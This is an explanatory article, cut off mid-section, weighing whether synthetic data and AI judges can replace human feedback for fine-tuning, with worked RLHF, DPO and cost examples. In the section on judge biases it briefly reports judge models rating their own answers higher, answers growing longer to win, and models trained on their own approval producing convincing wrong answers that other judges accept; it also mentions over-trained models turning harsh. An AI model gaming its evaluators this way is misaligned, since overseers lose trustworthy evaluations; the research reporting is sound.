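# Whether synthetic data can replace human feedback for domain-specific fine-tuning of language models

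## The claim that synthetic data will replace human feedback, and the reply

Domain-specific fine-tuning is further training that fits a general language model to one field, organisation or task, such as drafting contracts or processing insurance claims. It requires examples of good work and judgements about which work is good. Developers at first got both from people, whose rankings, corrections, ideal answers and scoring criteria are together called human feedback. Since about 2023, developers have taken a growing share of this material from language models instead. Training material that a model produces is called synthetic data, and it is far cheaper and faster to produce. Some people in the industry expect it to replace human feedback entirely, while others expect specialists to remain necessary for decades.

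Matt Fitzpatrick is chief executive of Invisible Technologies, which supplies AI developers with training data made by people and builds custom AI software for other businesses. In a podcast interview released on 31 December 2025, 20VC's *Matt Fitzpatrick* (2025), he said that when he took the job in January 2025, the objection he always heard was that synthetic data would end the need for human feedback within two to three years. That would be between early 2027 and early 2028. Business Insider's *CEO of AI training startup says humans will still be involved* quotes his reply: "From first principles, that actually doesn't make very much sense."

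### Fitzpatrick's argument

Fitzpatrick gave two main reasons on 20VC. The first was that there are too many kinds of task for AI to master quickly, since each demands accuracy in a particular language and cultural setting. The second was that some industries, such as law, hold vast amounts of information that has never been public. He concluded that generative AI would need "humans in the loop for decades to come".

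The timescale is the weakest part of this argument. In its outlook for 2026, Invisible Technologies commits only to "the next decade", and expects synthetic data to automate large portions of the labelling work during that time. Fitzpatrick was less sure a week before the 20VC episode, when he conceded in Moonshots Podcast's *moonshots ep218 ai benchmarks recursive learning transcript* (2025) that developers might run out of things to train on in 10 or 15 years.

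That earlier conversation is more useful than the dates because it gives the reasoning behind the claim. Fitzpatrick's main example is a law firm with documents that set out how it wants a merger or acquisition agreement to look, which no general model has seen. He also pointed to knowledge that nobody has written down, such as the experience the best salespeople work from, which a developer has no record of to train on. Another example is an insurer that wants a model to write ten-page claims reports. Somebody has to compare the model's reports with those written by the staff who did the work before, and judge whether the model's are good enough.

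Not all of these examples show a need for human feedback. The law firm's example supports giving the model access to the firm's documents. Another model could then, in principle, write the training examples without lawyers labeling anything. The salesperson's experience makes a stronger case for human feedback because it isn't written down. The insurer's comparison makes a still stronger case in one respect, because the insurer decides what counts as acceptable. However, a firm may need far fewer people to test a model than to train one.

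Fitzpatrick also conceded that he does not think reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model toward answers that people are predicted to prefer, matters even now for a model's general ability. He sees a need for human feedback in specific tasks. The work has shifted from simple labelling, such as "is this a cat or a dog", to work for people with master's degrees and doctorates, and to simulated environments in which a model practises a task. He said a developer who wants a model that can discuss seventeenth-century French architecture in French will want experts in that subject to check the answers.

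Alexander Wissner-Gross, one of the podcast's hosts, objected that Bloomberg had trained a financial model on its large private archive, only for general models trained mostly on public data to overtake it within months. Fitzpatrick replied that he was proposing that companies adapt existing models, not build their own. His reply is fair up to a point. Bloomberg's experience is evidence against the idea that private data gives a company a lasting lead in a broad field such as finance, but it is less relevant to whether a general model can predict one firm's preferred wording.

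Wissner-Gross's other objection was that an hour an expert spends building a practice environment may teach a model more than an hour spent rating answers, so the human time per task should fall. Fitzpatrick answered that people had been making this argument for five years, and that tasks with several steps of reasoning still went better with human feedback. He mentioned "a whole host of studies" showing that human and synthetic data work best together, but named none. Both could be right, since the hours per task can fall while the number of tasks grows. Wissner-Gross granted that human feedback has value, and asked how much of it AI could soon generate for itself. His "two to three years" was an outer limit for when AI systems would match human machine-learning researchers, and he gave no date for the end of human feedback.

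Fitzpatrick has a stake in the answer because Invisible runs a marketplace for freelance specialists who help train models. Business Insider reported that the company raised $100 million at a valuation of $2 billion. One Moonshots host disclosed that he advises the company. Wissner-Gross said he has no financial interest in it.

### The case for full replacement

Fitzpatrick did not say who had told him that human feedback was finished. The best-known person to have said something close is Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. MediaPost's *Sam Altman's Warning*, a critical commentary, quotes his answer to an interviewer's question about training on synthetic data: "I believe you could get there entirely on synthetic data." The interview was The Most Interesting Thing in AI's *Sam Altman on Where AI Models Go Next, with Nicholas Thompson*, released on 29 April 2026. Futurism had reported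 an earlier remark by Altman that he was "pretty confident that soon all data will be synthetic data".

Altman supported the claim with a thought experiment. He asked whether a model trained on no human data could eventually surpass human mathematical knowledge, and he thought it could. Mathematics suits the argument unusually well because a proof checker can confirm a proof without human judgment, whereas no such checker exists for a merger agreement. Altman was also talking about training data in general, including the text from which a model first learns language, and he did not discuss who should judge a specialist's work. His commercial interest is the opposite of Fitzpatrick's, since OpenAI sells access to models that customers use to produce synthetic data.

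Some researchers made a claim closer to the one Fitzpatrick was answering. In *Lecture 7* of his course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert says that early papers on AI feedback, where a model supplies the preference labels instead of a person, claimed it could fully replace human data, especially for chat. He cites two groups from 2023, one led by Lee and the other by Cui. Later studies tested a wider range of abilities, including reasoning, and had more mixed results.

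Companies that sell human data usually reply that synthetic data has a ceiling. Mercor, a competitor of Invisible, argues that a new model inherits the mistakes and quirks of the model that wrote its data, so synthetic data alone cannot carry a model past the best one that already exists. Invisible similarly says that the Chinese developer DeepSeek's use of another company's model produced a capped imitation.

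This is too strong as a general rule. Lambert describes a method that uses no stronger teacher. Cursor, which makes coding software, had a judge model check its Composer 2.5 model's work against a list of common bugs. When the judge found a bug, it inserted a hint into the text, and Cursor then trained Composer to produce without the hint what it had produced with it. The training text was synthetic, but the model still improved on its own earlier work because the hint added information. The limit on improvement therefore depends on whether new information enters the training loop, and in a specialist field that information may have to come from a specialist.

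### How feedback trains a model

Whether a person can be replaced depends on what that person does, and this varies from one training step to the next.

A developer starts with a model that has already learned to predict text. The first step is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer collects prompts and pairs each with an ideal answer. Training then raises the probability that the model assigns to each successive word of that answer. A law firm might use a few thousand requests for contract clauses, each paired with a clause that one of its lawyers would approve.

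The legal publisher Thomson Reuters (2026) explains that training a model on one field can overwrite abilities it had before, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. It cites a 2024 study by Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, who found that this mainly eroded the model's ability to follow instructions, and its knowledge less. That loss is serious for legal work because a lawyer's reasoning must be presented in a prescribed form.

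Ideal answers take a long time to write, and for many tasks a person can more easily say which of two answers is better. That judgement produces a preference pair: two answers to one prompt, with a label on the preferred one. A developer collects many such pairs and uses them to train a reward model, a separate model that gives any answer a score. The usual link between scores and labels is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives answer A the score r(A) and answer B the score r(B), the formula sets the probability that a labeller prefers A at

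P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose the reward model scores one draft of a confidentiality clause at 2 and another at 1. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that a lawyer prefers the first draft is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the lawyer's choice. If the lawyer picks the first draft, the penalty is −ln 0.73, about 0.31, and training moves the scores slightly further apart. If the lawyer picks the second, the penalty is −ln 0.27, about 1.31, and training pushes the scores toward each other nearly three times as hard. If 73 of every 100 lawyers preferred the first draft, the scores would settle about one point apart.

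The formula uses only the difference between scores, so drafts scored 12 and 11 give the same probability, 0.73, as drafts scored 2 and 1. A reward model built on preference pairs therefore estimates which clause lawyers like better, but not whether either clause would hold up in court. The formula also applies regardless of where the label came from. A developer can easily replace a lawyer's choice with a judge model's choice without changing the mathematics, but the result then depends on the quality of the judge model's labels.

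In reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more probable. Developers normally subtract from each score a penalty that grows as the language model drifts from its starting point, because a reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those it was trained on. *Feeding the machine*, an article on the data-labelling trade, attributes ChatGPT's fluency to this procedure, in which contractors rated the chatbot's responses and a second model trained on the ratings rewarded it for responses that people would probably like.

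A developer can do without the reward model when outputs can be checked mechanically. Software is the usual case, since a program either compiles and passes its tests or doesn't. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026), a Chinese article on people who train AI systems, contrasts this with financial analysis and advertising copy, which have no objective test of quality.

Direct preference optimisation, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It compares the model in training with a frozen copy of its starting version, and scores each answer by how much more probable it has become relative to that copy. Training puts these scores into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the language model directly, so that the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. The method is simpler and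 takes less computation, but it needs the same preference labels.

### Five jobs that people do

The article by 科技迷M follows a worker, identified by the pseudonym Katya, who lost her content marketing work to AI and then took a job with Mercor. On her first project, several hundred people invented questions a user might ask a chatbot, wrote an ideal response to each, and then listed in detail the standards that made it ideal. A single task took hours, and other workers reviewed the result. After a supervisor announced that the project was cancelled, Katya moved to another, where she rated real conversations for tone and for how well the chatbot had followed instructions.

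"Human feedback" thus covers several kinds of work, and a model may be able to take over one kind but not another. The table lists five, using a model that drafts merger agreements as the example.

| Job | What the person supplies | Where it enters training | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the tasks | The prompts, and how many of each kind | Every step | The clauses the firm drafts most often, and the rare ones that cause trouble |
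| Writing ideal answers | A finished answer to imitate | Supervised fine-tuning | A partner's own version of an indemnity clause |
| Ranking answers | The label on a preference pair | The reward model, or direct preference optimisation | A lawyer's choice between two drafts |
| Writing the criteria | A rubric, meaning a list of weighted criteria for one task | Scores during reinforcement learning, and evaluation | "Caps the seller's liability at the agreed sum", with a weight |
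| Supplying ground truth | The fact that makes an answer right or wrong | Evaluation, and rewards where a check is possible | Whether the draft matches the terms the parties agreed |

Ranking and ground truth are easy to confuse because lawyers often prefer a draft for being correct. The two differ when a lawyer prefers a fluent draft and misses an error in it. The label then records a real preference for a wrong answer, and training on it makes the error more likely.

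### Lambert's position, stage by stage

Fitzpatrick and Altman don't divide the work up this way. Nathan Lambert comes closer in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, where his answer varies by stage.

He considers the matter nearly settled for ideal answers. Models of the GPT-3.5 generation were too unreliable to write or supervise training data, but GPT-4 and its contemporaries were good enough. Within a year or two, he says, models wrote better answers than most people could provide at scale, except on the hardest reasoning problems. The size of the datasets shows how far developers have relied on model-written answers. Stanford's Alpaca, an early synthetic set from 2023, had 52,000 prompts and roughly 10 million tokens, the word fragments that models process. OpenThoughts 3, from 2025, had 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens. Human writers could not plausibly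 have produced the second dataset at a comparable price.

Lambert calls the picture on ranking mixed. Academic studies find that synthetic preference labels perform about as well as human ones, yet the leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. Their behavior is suggestive evidence at best, since companies guard many things whose value outsiders can't test. In his lecture, Lambert adds that the advantage may come less from the labels than from the prompts that real users send and the signals they leave while using a product. If so, some of the apparent value of ranking comes from the choice of tasks. He also notes that no study has mapped the balance between human and AI labels across all domains, partly because academics struggle to get good human data.

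He thinks people are hardest to replace in establishing ground truth. A judge model can score many answers cheaply, but somebody still has to write the test questions and establish the correct answers. His general rule is that synthetic data dominates wherever models are more reliable than people, and people remain essential at the limits of what models can do.

Lambert also has an interest in the question, though a less direct one than a company that sells labels or models. *Synthetic Data* is a chapter of his book, which Manning publishes commercially, and he is the first author of Tülu 3, one of the projects whose synthetic datasets he recommends as a starting point. His rule is also hard to apply to a narrow field, because a developer needs a specialist's answers to judge whether a model is more reliable than the specialist. Most of the evidence for the rule comes from chat, mathematics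 and code.

He advises that developers rarely need to build their own judge model, because the leading general models are already trained hard for judging. He makes one exception, for tasks involving private data that is not on the public internet, and this is directly relevant to Fitzpatrick's law firm.

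## How a model takes the place of the human labeller

Language models can now supply every part of a preference pair: the prompt, both answers and the label. One model, the generator, writes the prompts and answers. Another, the judge model, is prompted to pick the better answer. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) built such a pipeline from models that anyone can download, and described each step in *Human or Synthetic?*.

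### The pipeline, step by step

A generator that gets the same request thousands of times repeats a few stock openings. To vary the prompts, Banerjee and colleagues began each request with a persona, a short description of an imagined person drawn at random from a public collection. They also showed the generator one conversation from an older human-labelled dataset as a guide to format and length, and told it to choose a different topic. The generator then wrote the imagined person's question and, in longer conversations, the replies and follow-up questions.

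They ran the generator twice on the final question to get two answers. A language model chooses each word partly at random, so the two answers usually differ.

Programs then stripped out preambles such as "Certainly!" and removed conversations whose length was atypical of human ones or that contained a five-word phrase found in more than 5% of the set. This left about half of the 214,528 conversations. The judge compared each pair of answers 32 times, in random order, and the majority vote decided the label. Dropping the few ties left 105,128 preference pairs. The team fine-tuned a model on the preferred answers alone, then applied direct preference optimisation to the full pairs.

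Suppose a developer uses this pipeline to train a model that drafts commercial contracts. The persona is a purchasing manager at a dairy company, and the generator writes a request for a three-year confidentiality clause to cover talks with a packaging supplier. One answer is 80 words long, sets the three-year term and exempts information that is already public. The other is 200 words long and sounds more formal, but it omits the exemption. Both pass the filters. The short answer appears first in 16 of the 32 comparisons and wins 15 of them. It appears second in the other 16 and wins 11. With 26 votes to 6, it becomes the preferred answer, and training makes answers like it more probable. If the developer had used a single vote with the short answer in second place, the long one would have had a 5 in 16 chance of winning.

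Suppose the dairy company's lawyers insist that every such clause name the court that would hear a dispute, and only the longer draft names one. The judge has no access to that rule, so all 32 votes may favour the wrong draft. Repeating the vote amplifies any tendency the judge already has. If each vote has an independent 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 84% of the time, but if the chance is 40%, the majority is wrong about 84% of the time.

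### What four methods still take from people

Much of this pipeline comes from methods published between 2022 and 2024. Each saved a great deal of human work but still started from something people had written.

In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) automated the choice of tasks and the writing of ideal answers. They and their labmates wrote 175 seed tasks with example answers, such as suggesting a breakfast without eggs. At each step they showed OpenAI's GPT-3 eight tasks, normally six human-written ones and two of its own, and had it write more. GPT-3 also wrote inputs and answers for the new tasks, and a filter rejected any task whose wording overlapped too much with an existing one. The pool grew to 52,445 tasks.

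One of the authors checked 200 of the results and found only 54% valid in every part. Training GPT-3 on this material nevertheless raised its score on unseen tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, on a 100-point measure of overlap with reference answers. An OpenAI model trained on human-written answers scored 40.8. Wang and colleagues explain the gain by noting that many flawed examples still had the right format or were partly correct. Such examples were useful to a model that could barely follow instructions. Current models already follow instructions, so a firm that fine-tunes one has less to gain from flawed examples.

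Humans wrote only 175 tasks, and *REFINE-AF* (2025), a later method, started from the same ones. But these tasks are general, so a law firm would have to write its own.

In Anthropic's method, a model replaced human labellers in ranking answers, but only for harm. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) lists 16 principles for revising answers and 16 for comparing them. In the first stage, a model answered a prompt meant to draw out a harmful answer, criticised its own answer under a randomly drawn principle and rewrote it, repeating this four times. The team fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, that model wrote two answers to each prompt and a judge model chose between them, again under a random principle. These choices helped to train a reward model for reinforcement learning.

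Crowdworkers rated the resulting model less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than a model trained on human labels for harm. A page or two of principles had thus replaced tens of thousands of labels. The method still relied on people, however. Crowdworkers had written 42,496 of the provocative prompts, and the reward model learned from 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness as well as 182,831 AI comparisons about harm. Too much training also made the model harsh with some users and led it to add stock reassurances to its replies. A firm could use its drafting manual in the same way as the principles, as long as the manual covers what its lawyers care about.

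Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) extended AI labelling to general chat in *UltraFeedback*. They collected 63,967 prompts from public datasets and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one, so that the answers would differ in style and quality. GPT-4 saw the four answers together and scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It used a written description of each score and had to give its reasons. People supplied the scoring standards and, indirectly, many of the prompts, some of which came from conversations that chatbot users had shared.

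Three students then compared 400 pairs of answers to check GPT-4's labels. GPT-4 agreed with a given student 59.7% of the time, and the students agreed with one another about 56% of the time. Guessing would have produced 33% agreement, since ties counted as a third option. GPT-4 could therefore replace one of these students, but the students disagreed so often that their agreement with GPT-4 is weak evidence that its labels were correct.

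Self-rewarding models go furthest in replacing the human labeller, because the same model writes the answers and judges them. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to judge answers, which they derived from human rankings. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each answer three times. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores formed a preference pair, and training on these pairs produced the model for the next round.

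After two such rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo had risen from 9.9% to 20.4%, with GPT-4 as the judge. Its own judging also improved, mostly because of the human examples of judging. Without them, the model matched human rankings on 65.1% of pairs. The examples raised this to 78.7%, and the two rounds of self-reward added only another three points. Gains in mathematics and reasoning were small, and Yuan and colleagues thought the method mainly helped the model use knowledge it already had. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) tries to improve mathematics by having the model judge each step of its reasoning instead of the whole answer.

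### The early evidence for replacement

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023) compared AI labels with human labels. They took datasets in which people had already chosen between pairs of answers, and had a large version of PaLM 2 label the same pairs. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, then used each to train a much smaller version of PaLM 2. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful replies and giving harmless replies. People then ranked or rated the results, with three raters for each case.

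| Measure | Trained on AI labels | Trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 71% | 73% |
| The same, corrected for length | 59% | 61% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | 63% | 64% |
| The same, corrected for length | 61% | 61% |
| Replies rated harmless (starting model: 64%) | 88% | 76% |
| Reward model's accuracy on human preferences, summaries | 74.2% | 79.3% |
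| Reward model's accuracy on human preferences, helpful replies | 67.8% | 76.0% |

The small gaps in the uncorrected preference rates were not statistically significant, and raters who saw both models' summaries split evenly. Both models wrote longer summaries than the starting model, which explains part of their apparent advantage over it, but the two were still level after correcting for length. The reward models trained on AI labels predicted people's preferences less accurately, but the language models trained with them did about as well or better. Lee and colleagues concluded that a reward model's accuracy is an imperfect guide to its usefulness.

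They also tried adding AI labels to the human ones for summarisation, and found no improvement over human labels alone. This is evidence against Fitzpatrick's general claim that the two kinds of label work best together, but it comes from only one simple task.

The experiment supports replacing human labellers only to rank answers, on tasks that need no specialist training. People still wrote the Reddit posts and the users' side of the conversations. Lee and colleagues wrote that trained human experts should remain the gold standard in medicine and law.

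Later work narrowed the claim further. Lambert reports that in broader tests, the best arrangement was to send the difficult comparisons to people and most of the rest to a model. He describes human labels as noisy but not very biased, and AI labels as consistent but biased. In a large dataset, random errors tend to cancel out, whereas a judge's systematic error affects every label of the same kind. Lee and colleagues also compared equal numbers of labels. When Banerjee and colleagues held spending equal instead, synthetic data did far better at small budgets.

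### Learning from a stronger teacher

The judge in Lee and colleagues' main experiment was much larger than the model it helped to train. Training a model this way is a form of distillation, in which a weaker model (the student) learns from the output of a stronger one (the teacher). A teacher can write the answers as well as label them. For instance, Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-3's answers with those of a stronger OpenAI model, and *How to Generate and Use Synthetic Data for Finetuning* reports that this improved the trained model by a further 10%.

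In the simplest kind of distillation, the student learns only by imitating finished answers that the teacher wrote. In use, however, the student has to continue its own text, so an early mistake can lead to a situation that never came up in training, where another mistake is more likely. Such mistakes can build up further in long documents.

Lambert describes an alternative, on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the answer and the teacher assesses every token of it. The training signal for each token is

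signal = ln(teacher's probability) − ln(student's probability)

Suppose the student gives the word "indemnify" a probability of 0.2 at some point in a clause. If the teacher gives it 0.6, the signal is ln(0.6/0.2), about +1.1, and training raises the word's probability there. If the teacher gives it 0.05, the signal is about −1.4, and training lowers it. The student therefore gets guidance on its own mistakes word by word, whereas a preference label covers a whole answer. The method needs the teacher's probabilities and often requires both models to split text into tokens in the same way. A firm will find this easiest with a teacher it can run itself.

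A firm that fine-tunes a small model has one advantage over a leading laboratory because models stronger than its own already exist. It can use one of them as a teacher to write and rank most of its training examples, and the small model can improve a lot before it reaches the teacher's level. However, the firm still has to supply information about which clauses its partners would sign, because the teacher lacks it.

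Contracts may also restrict the use of a commercial teacher. *How to Generate and Use Synthetic Data for Finetuning* warns that breaking a provider's terms carries legal risk, and mentions that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had its account suspended after training a model on GPT output. Cost also constrains firms that keep everything on their own computers. According to *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models* (2026), having a teacher score every candidate answer is expensive, while small models that rely only on their own judgements tend to drift. As a compromise, the paper takes one answer from the teacher as a known good example and lets the small model judge its own attempts with that example in view.

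A laboratory that has the strongest model has no better model to learn from, but it can still gain something from its own model's judgement. Lee and colleagues had a small PaLM 2 model score its own replies during training, and people preferred the trained model's replies to the original's 66% of the time. A model may recognise good answers more reliably than it writes them, and training can narrow that gap without adding new facts.

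The laboratory can also turn the model into a temporary teacher by giving it extra information, as Cursor did with its hints about bugs. In a related method that Lambert describes, the model sees a correct answer to a problem, and training moves its unaided attempts toward what it would write with that help. This method requires knowing the correct answer beforehand. A program can check the answers in Lambert's practice exercise, which is reversing a string of letters, but it can't check a merger agreement that way.

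### Biases in judge models, and how well the remedies work

Judge models can favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, because of its length, or because they wrote it. Lee and colleagues measured the position effect by showing each pair in both orders. The largest PaLM 2 model picked the same position both times in 18% of cases, the mid-sized one in 21% and the smallest in 56%. When this happened, the largest model nearly always picked the first answer and the other two nearly always picked the second, so no single correction would work for every judge.

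The standard remedy is to run both orders and average the results, or to shuffle the order over many votes, as Banerjee and colleagues did. This removes most of the advantage an answer gets from its position. If the judge was responding only to position, though, averaging can't recover a real preference, and the pair ends up as a tie or near-tie.

Length is harder to deal with because a longer answer is sometimes better. The average answer more than doubled in length over Yuan and colleagues' two rounds of self-reward, and they acknowledged that this may have contributed to the rising win rate. Developers can filter out answers of unusual length or correct the results statistically, as Lee and colleagues did. Some tell the judge to ignore length and order, as in a prompt from *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), but a developer still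 needs to swap the answers to find out whether the instruction works.

Lambert reports research on self-preference in which models rated their own answers above those of other models. The usual precaution is to use a judge from a different model family than the generator. The risk is smaller when one generator wrote both of the answers being compared, since neither then has an advantage. It is greater in a design like UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 scored the answers and was also one of the 17 models that wrote them.

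Clearer instructions can matter more than any of these corrections. Yuan and colleagues tried two prompts that asked the same model for a score out of five. When the prompt described five general grades of quality, the scores matched human rankings on 26.6% of pairs. When it awarded a point for each of five stated qualities, they matched on 65.1%. Rubrics take this approach further.

The evidence on repeated judging is less consistent. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) describes averaging several scores from a judge. Lee and colleagues tried a version of this, averaging over several written rationales, and found that it reduced agreement with people. Repeated judging is also expensive. Judging accounted for about $1,053 of the $1,068 cost of Banerjee and colleagues' helpfulness dataset.

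Their experiment gives some indication of how newer judges behave, since it used Qwen-3-32B, a model from 2025, to label the data. The judge voted 32 times on each pair. On average, 91.9% of the votes matched the majority for helpful replies, and 88.1% did for summaries. A judge that responded only to position would have averaged about 57%, so position was not the main influence on these votes. Length does not seem to explain the results either, because models trained on the synthetic data won more often at equal cost even though they wrote shorter answers than those trained on human data.

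Consistent votes can still be wrong, so the team also tested its separate evaluation judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Two of the authors labelled 50 comparisons for each task. On helpfulness, the judge agreed with them 72% and 76% of the time, and they agreed with each other 80% of the time. On summaries, the judge agreed with them 78% and 66% of the time, and they agreed with each other 60% of the time. These samples are small, and results on everyday chat and Reddit posts are weak evidence of how a judge would do in law or medicine. In a much larger comparison with a newer judge, Qwen3.8-27B, the two models agreed on 84% of helpfulness cases but only 66% of summaries, so the choice of judge can change about a third of the labels on a simple task.

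Using several judges does not reliably solve this. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) found that models trained on their own approval produced wrong answers that judges from other model families also accepted. But self-judging can work in other settings. In *Grad2Reward* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned nearly as much from its own judgements as from those of much larger models, including on two medical benchmarks.

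Banerjee and colleagues used judges with 20 to 32 billion parameters, and the largest commercial models may well do better. The PaLM 2 results suggest that position bias shrinks as models get stronger. It is less clear whether a model's preference for longer answers or for its own writing also shrinks.

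## What the same budget buys in human and in synthetic labels

Developers have limited budgets, and one human label costs as much as many synthetic ones. Banerjee and colleagues therefore spent the same amount on each kind of data and compared the resulting models.

### What a label costs

The estimate of $1.30 per human label comes from an earlier project that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for between 39,000 and 45,000 examples, or roughly $1.30 to $1.55 each. The estimate covers only the workers' pay.

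For synthetic data, they counted their models' input and output tokens and applied a commercial provider's prices. A preference pair cost $0.0102 for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summarisation, where the judge had to process more text. These prices include the prompt, both answers and all 32 of the judge's votes, so one vote on a helpfulness pair cost about 0.03 cents. At these rates, $1,000 buys 769 human-labelled examples or about 98,000 synthetic helpfulness pairs.

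Other estimates are similar. Lambert puts a human preference label in 2026 at $1 or more, sometimes above $10, and an AI label at less than a cent. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) also gives a cent or less for an AI judgement. Specialists cost far more than crowdworkers. If a lawyer's time costs $300 an hour and comparing two clauses takes ten minutes, each label costs $50.

### Early gains from synthetic data, late gains from human data

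Banerjee and colleagues trained Olmo 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They spent $100, $200, $300, $400 and $1,000 on each kind of data. For human data only, they also tested a $13,000 budget, which paid for 10,000 examples. A judge model then compared each trained model's answers to 2,048 test prompts with reference answers that people had preferred. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the trained model won.

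Synthetic data matched or beat human data at every budget where Banerjee and colleagues tested both. Most of the improvement came from the first few hundred dollars on helpfulness and the first $100 on summarisation. Further spending added little and sometimes made results worse. Olmo's win rate on helpfulness fell from 87.6% to 79.4% at the $1,000 level, while the share of its answers that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Banerjee and colleagues think data quality limited the gains, since one small generator wrote all the data and one judge labelled it.

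The best human dataset for helpfulness was HelpSteer3, in which annotators compared chatbot answers under written guidelines. Spending up to $1,000 on this data barely improved the models. Spending $13,000 raised Llama and Qwen above their best results with synthetic data, but not Olmo. The experiments included no human budget between $1,000 and $13,000 on this task, so human data could overtake synthetic data for those two models well below $13,000.

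On summarisation, human data never matched synthetic data. Llama reached a win rate of 59% with $13,000 of human data and 72% with synthetic data. Qwen could already summarise fairly well, but its win rate fell from 41% to 20% after training on 230 human-labelled examples. It needed about 6,000 examples, costing $7,800, to recover, and even 12,000 left it at 53%, well below its synthetic result. A small dataset may damage an existing skill before there is enough data to improve it. A firm that fine-tunes a capable model on a few hundred hand-labelled documents could have the same problem.

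Part of the synthetic lead on helpfulness may come from format. The generator used a conversation from Anthropic's human-labelled dataset as a style guide, and the test prompts came from the same dataset. HelpSteer3's examples are nearly six times as long. But format can't explain the whole lead, because Anthropic's human-labelled data also did worse than synthetic data at equal cost. In summarisation, the human training data and the test posts came from the same collection.

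Using an AI judge to measure success is a more serious limitation. One model labelled the synthetic summaries and another graded the trained models, and both had instructions to look for coverage, accuracy and coherence. Models trained on AI labels may simply have learned what such judges reward. The small human check on the grading can't rule this out.

The results also come from small models, ordinary annotators and everyday subjects. A stronger generator might raise the limit on what synthetic labels can achieve. In law or medicine, the judge might make more systematic errors, and human labels would cost much more. Banerjee and colleagues didn't test any specialist fields, so their dollar figures don't apply there.

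### When human data is the weaker source

One human dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, left all three models less helpful than they had been without any training. Its labels are inferred from Reddit votes. A comment counts as the better answer if it scored higher than another comment on the same post despite appearing later.

Banerjee and colleagues suggest several reasons for the failure. Votes depend on a comment's humour and visibility as well as its helpfulness. The answers are also forum comments, so training on them moved the models away from the style of an assistant. The dataset still performed badly after the researchers kept only four question-and-answer forums, required the winning comment to have more than twice the loser's score, and took one pair from each post.

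Reddit users voted without being asked which answer was more helpful, whereas HelpSteer3's annotators were asked that kind of question, and their labels improved the models steadily. Data is therefore not a gold standard merely because it came from people. A law firm's record of which drafts its partners signed could have the same weakness as the Reddit votes, since partners also sign drafts to meet deadlines.

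### Noise, bias and the crossover budget

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while synthetic labels are biased but not very noisy. This would explain the general pattern of these results, because buying more labels averages out the noise but doesn't reduce the bias.

A simple model, offered only as an illustration, turns this rule into a budget. Suppose a developer wants to estimate one quantity, such as how much higher lawyers rate a clause when it names a court. Each label equals the true value plus a random error with variance s². The average of n labels then has an expected squared error of s²/n. If a human label costs c, a budget of B buys B/c of them, so

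human error = s²c/B

A synthetic label costs k. For simplicity, it has the same noise, but it also has a bias b:

synthetic error = b² + s²k/B

At small budgets, the human error is larger because the developer can afford few labels. At large budgets, the synthetic error levels off at b² while the human error keeps falling. Setting the two equal and solving for B gives the crossover budget:

B = s²(c − k)/b²

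With s² = 1, c = $1.30, k = $0.01 and b = 0.01, the crossover is 1.29/0.0001, or $12,900.

| Budget | Human error (× 10,000) | Synthetic error (× 10,000) |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 130 | 2.0 |
| $1,000 | 13 | 1.1 |
| $12,900 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| $50,000 | 0.26 | 1.00 |

The $12,900 crossover is close to Banerjee and colleagues' $13,000 level, but this is not evidence for the model because nobody has measured b. If b were 0.02, the crossover would fall to $3,225.

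Suppose that in a specialist field a label costs $50 and the judge's bias is 0.05, because it has less information about the subject. The crossover is then about $20,000, or 400 human labels, compared with about 9,900 in the first example. The number of human labels needed is roughly s²/b², almost regardless of their price. If a judge had no information about a firm's rule and its bias were 0.5, lawyers' labels would become the better purchase after about $200, or four labels, although an estimate from four labels would still be poor.

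The model leaves out several things that matter in practice. Its human labels have no bias, but the Reddit votes show that real ones can. If human labels have a bias h, the crossover becomes s²(c − k)/(b² − h²), and there is no crossover when h is as large as b. This is one possible explanation of the summarisation results. The model also treats every label as independent, whereas examples from a single generator tend to repeat one another. It estimates one number instead of training a language model, so it can't reproduce the damage that small datasets did to Qwen. Finally, it applies the same judge bias to every comparison and doesn't cover mixing human and synthetic labels.

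### Combining human and synthetic labels

The simplest way to use both sources is to pool them. Banerjee and colleagues tried this with a budget of $13,000, spending between 95% and 99% of it on human data. A human label for helpfulness costs about 130 times as much as a synthetic one, so spending even 90% of the budget on human labels would buy 14 synthetic examples for each human one. The numbers of human and synthetic examples are nearly equal only when 99% goes to human labels.

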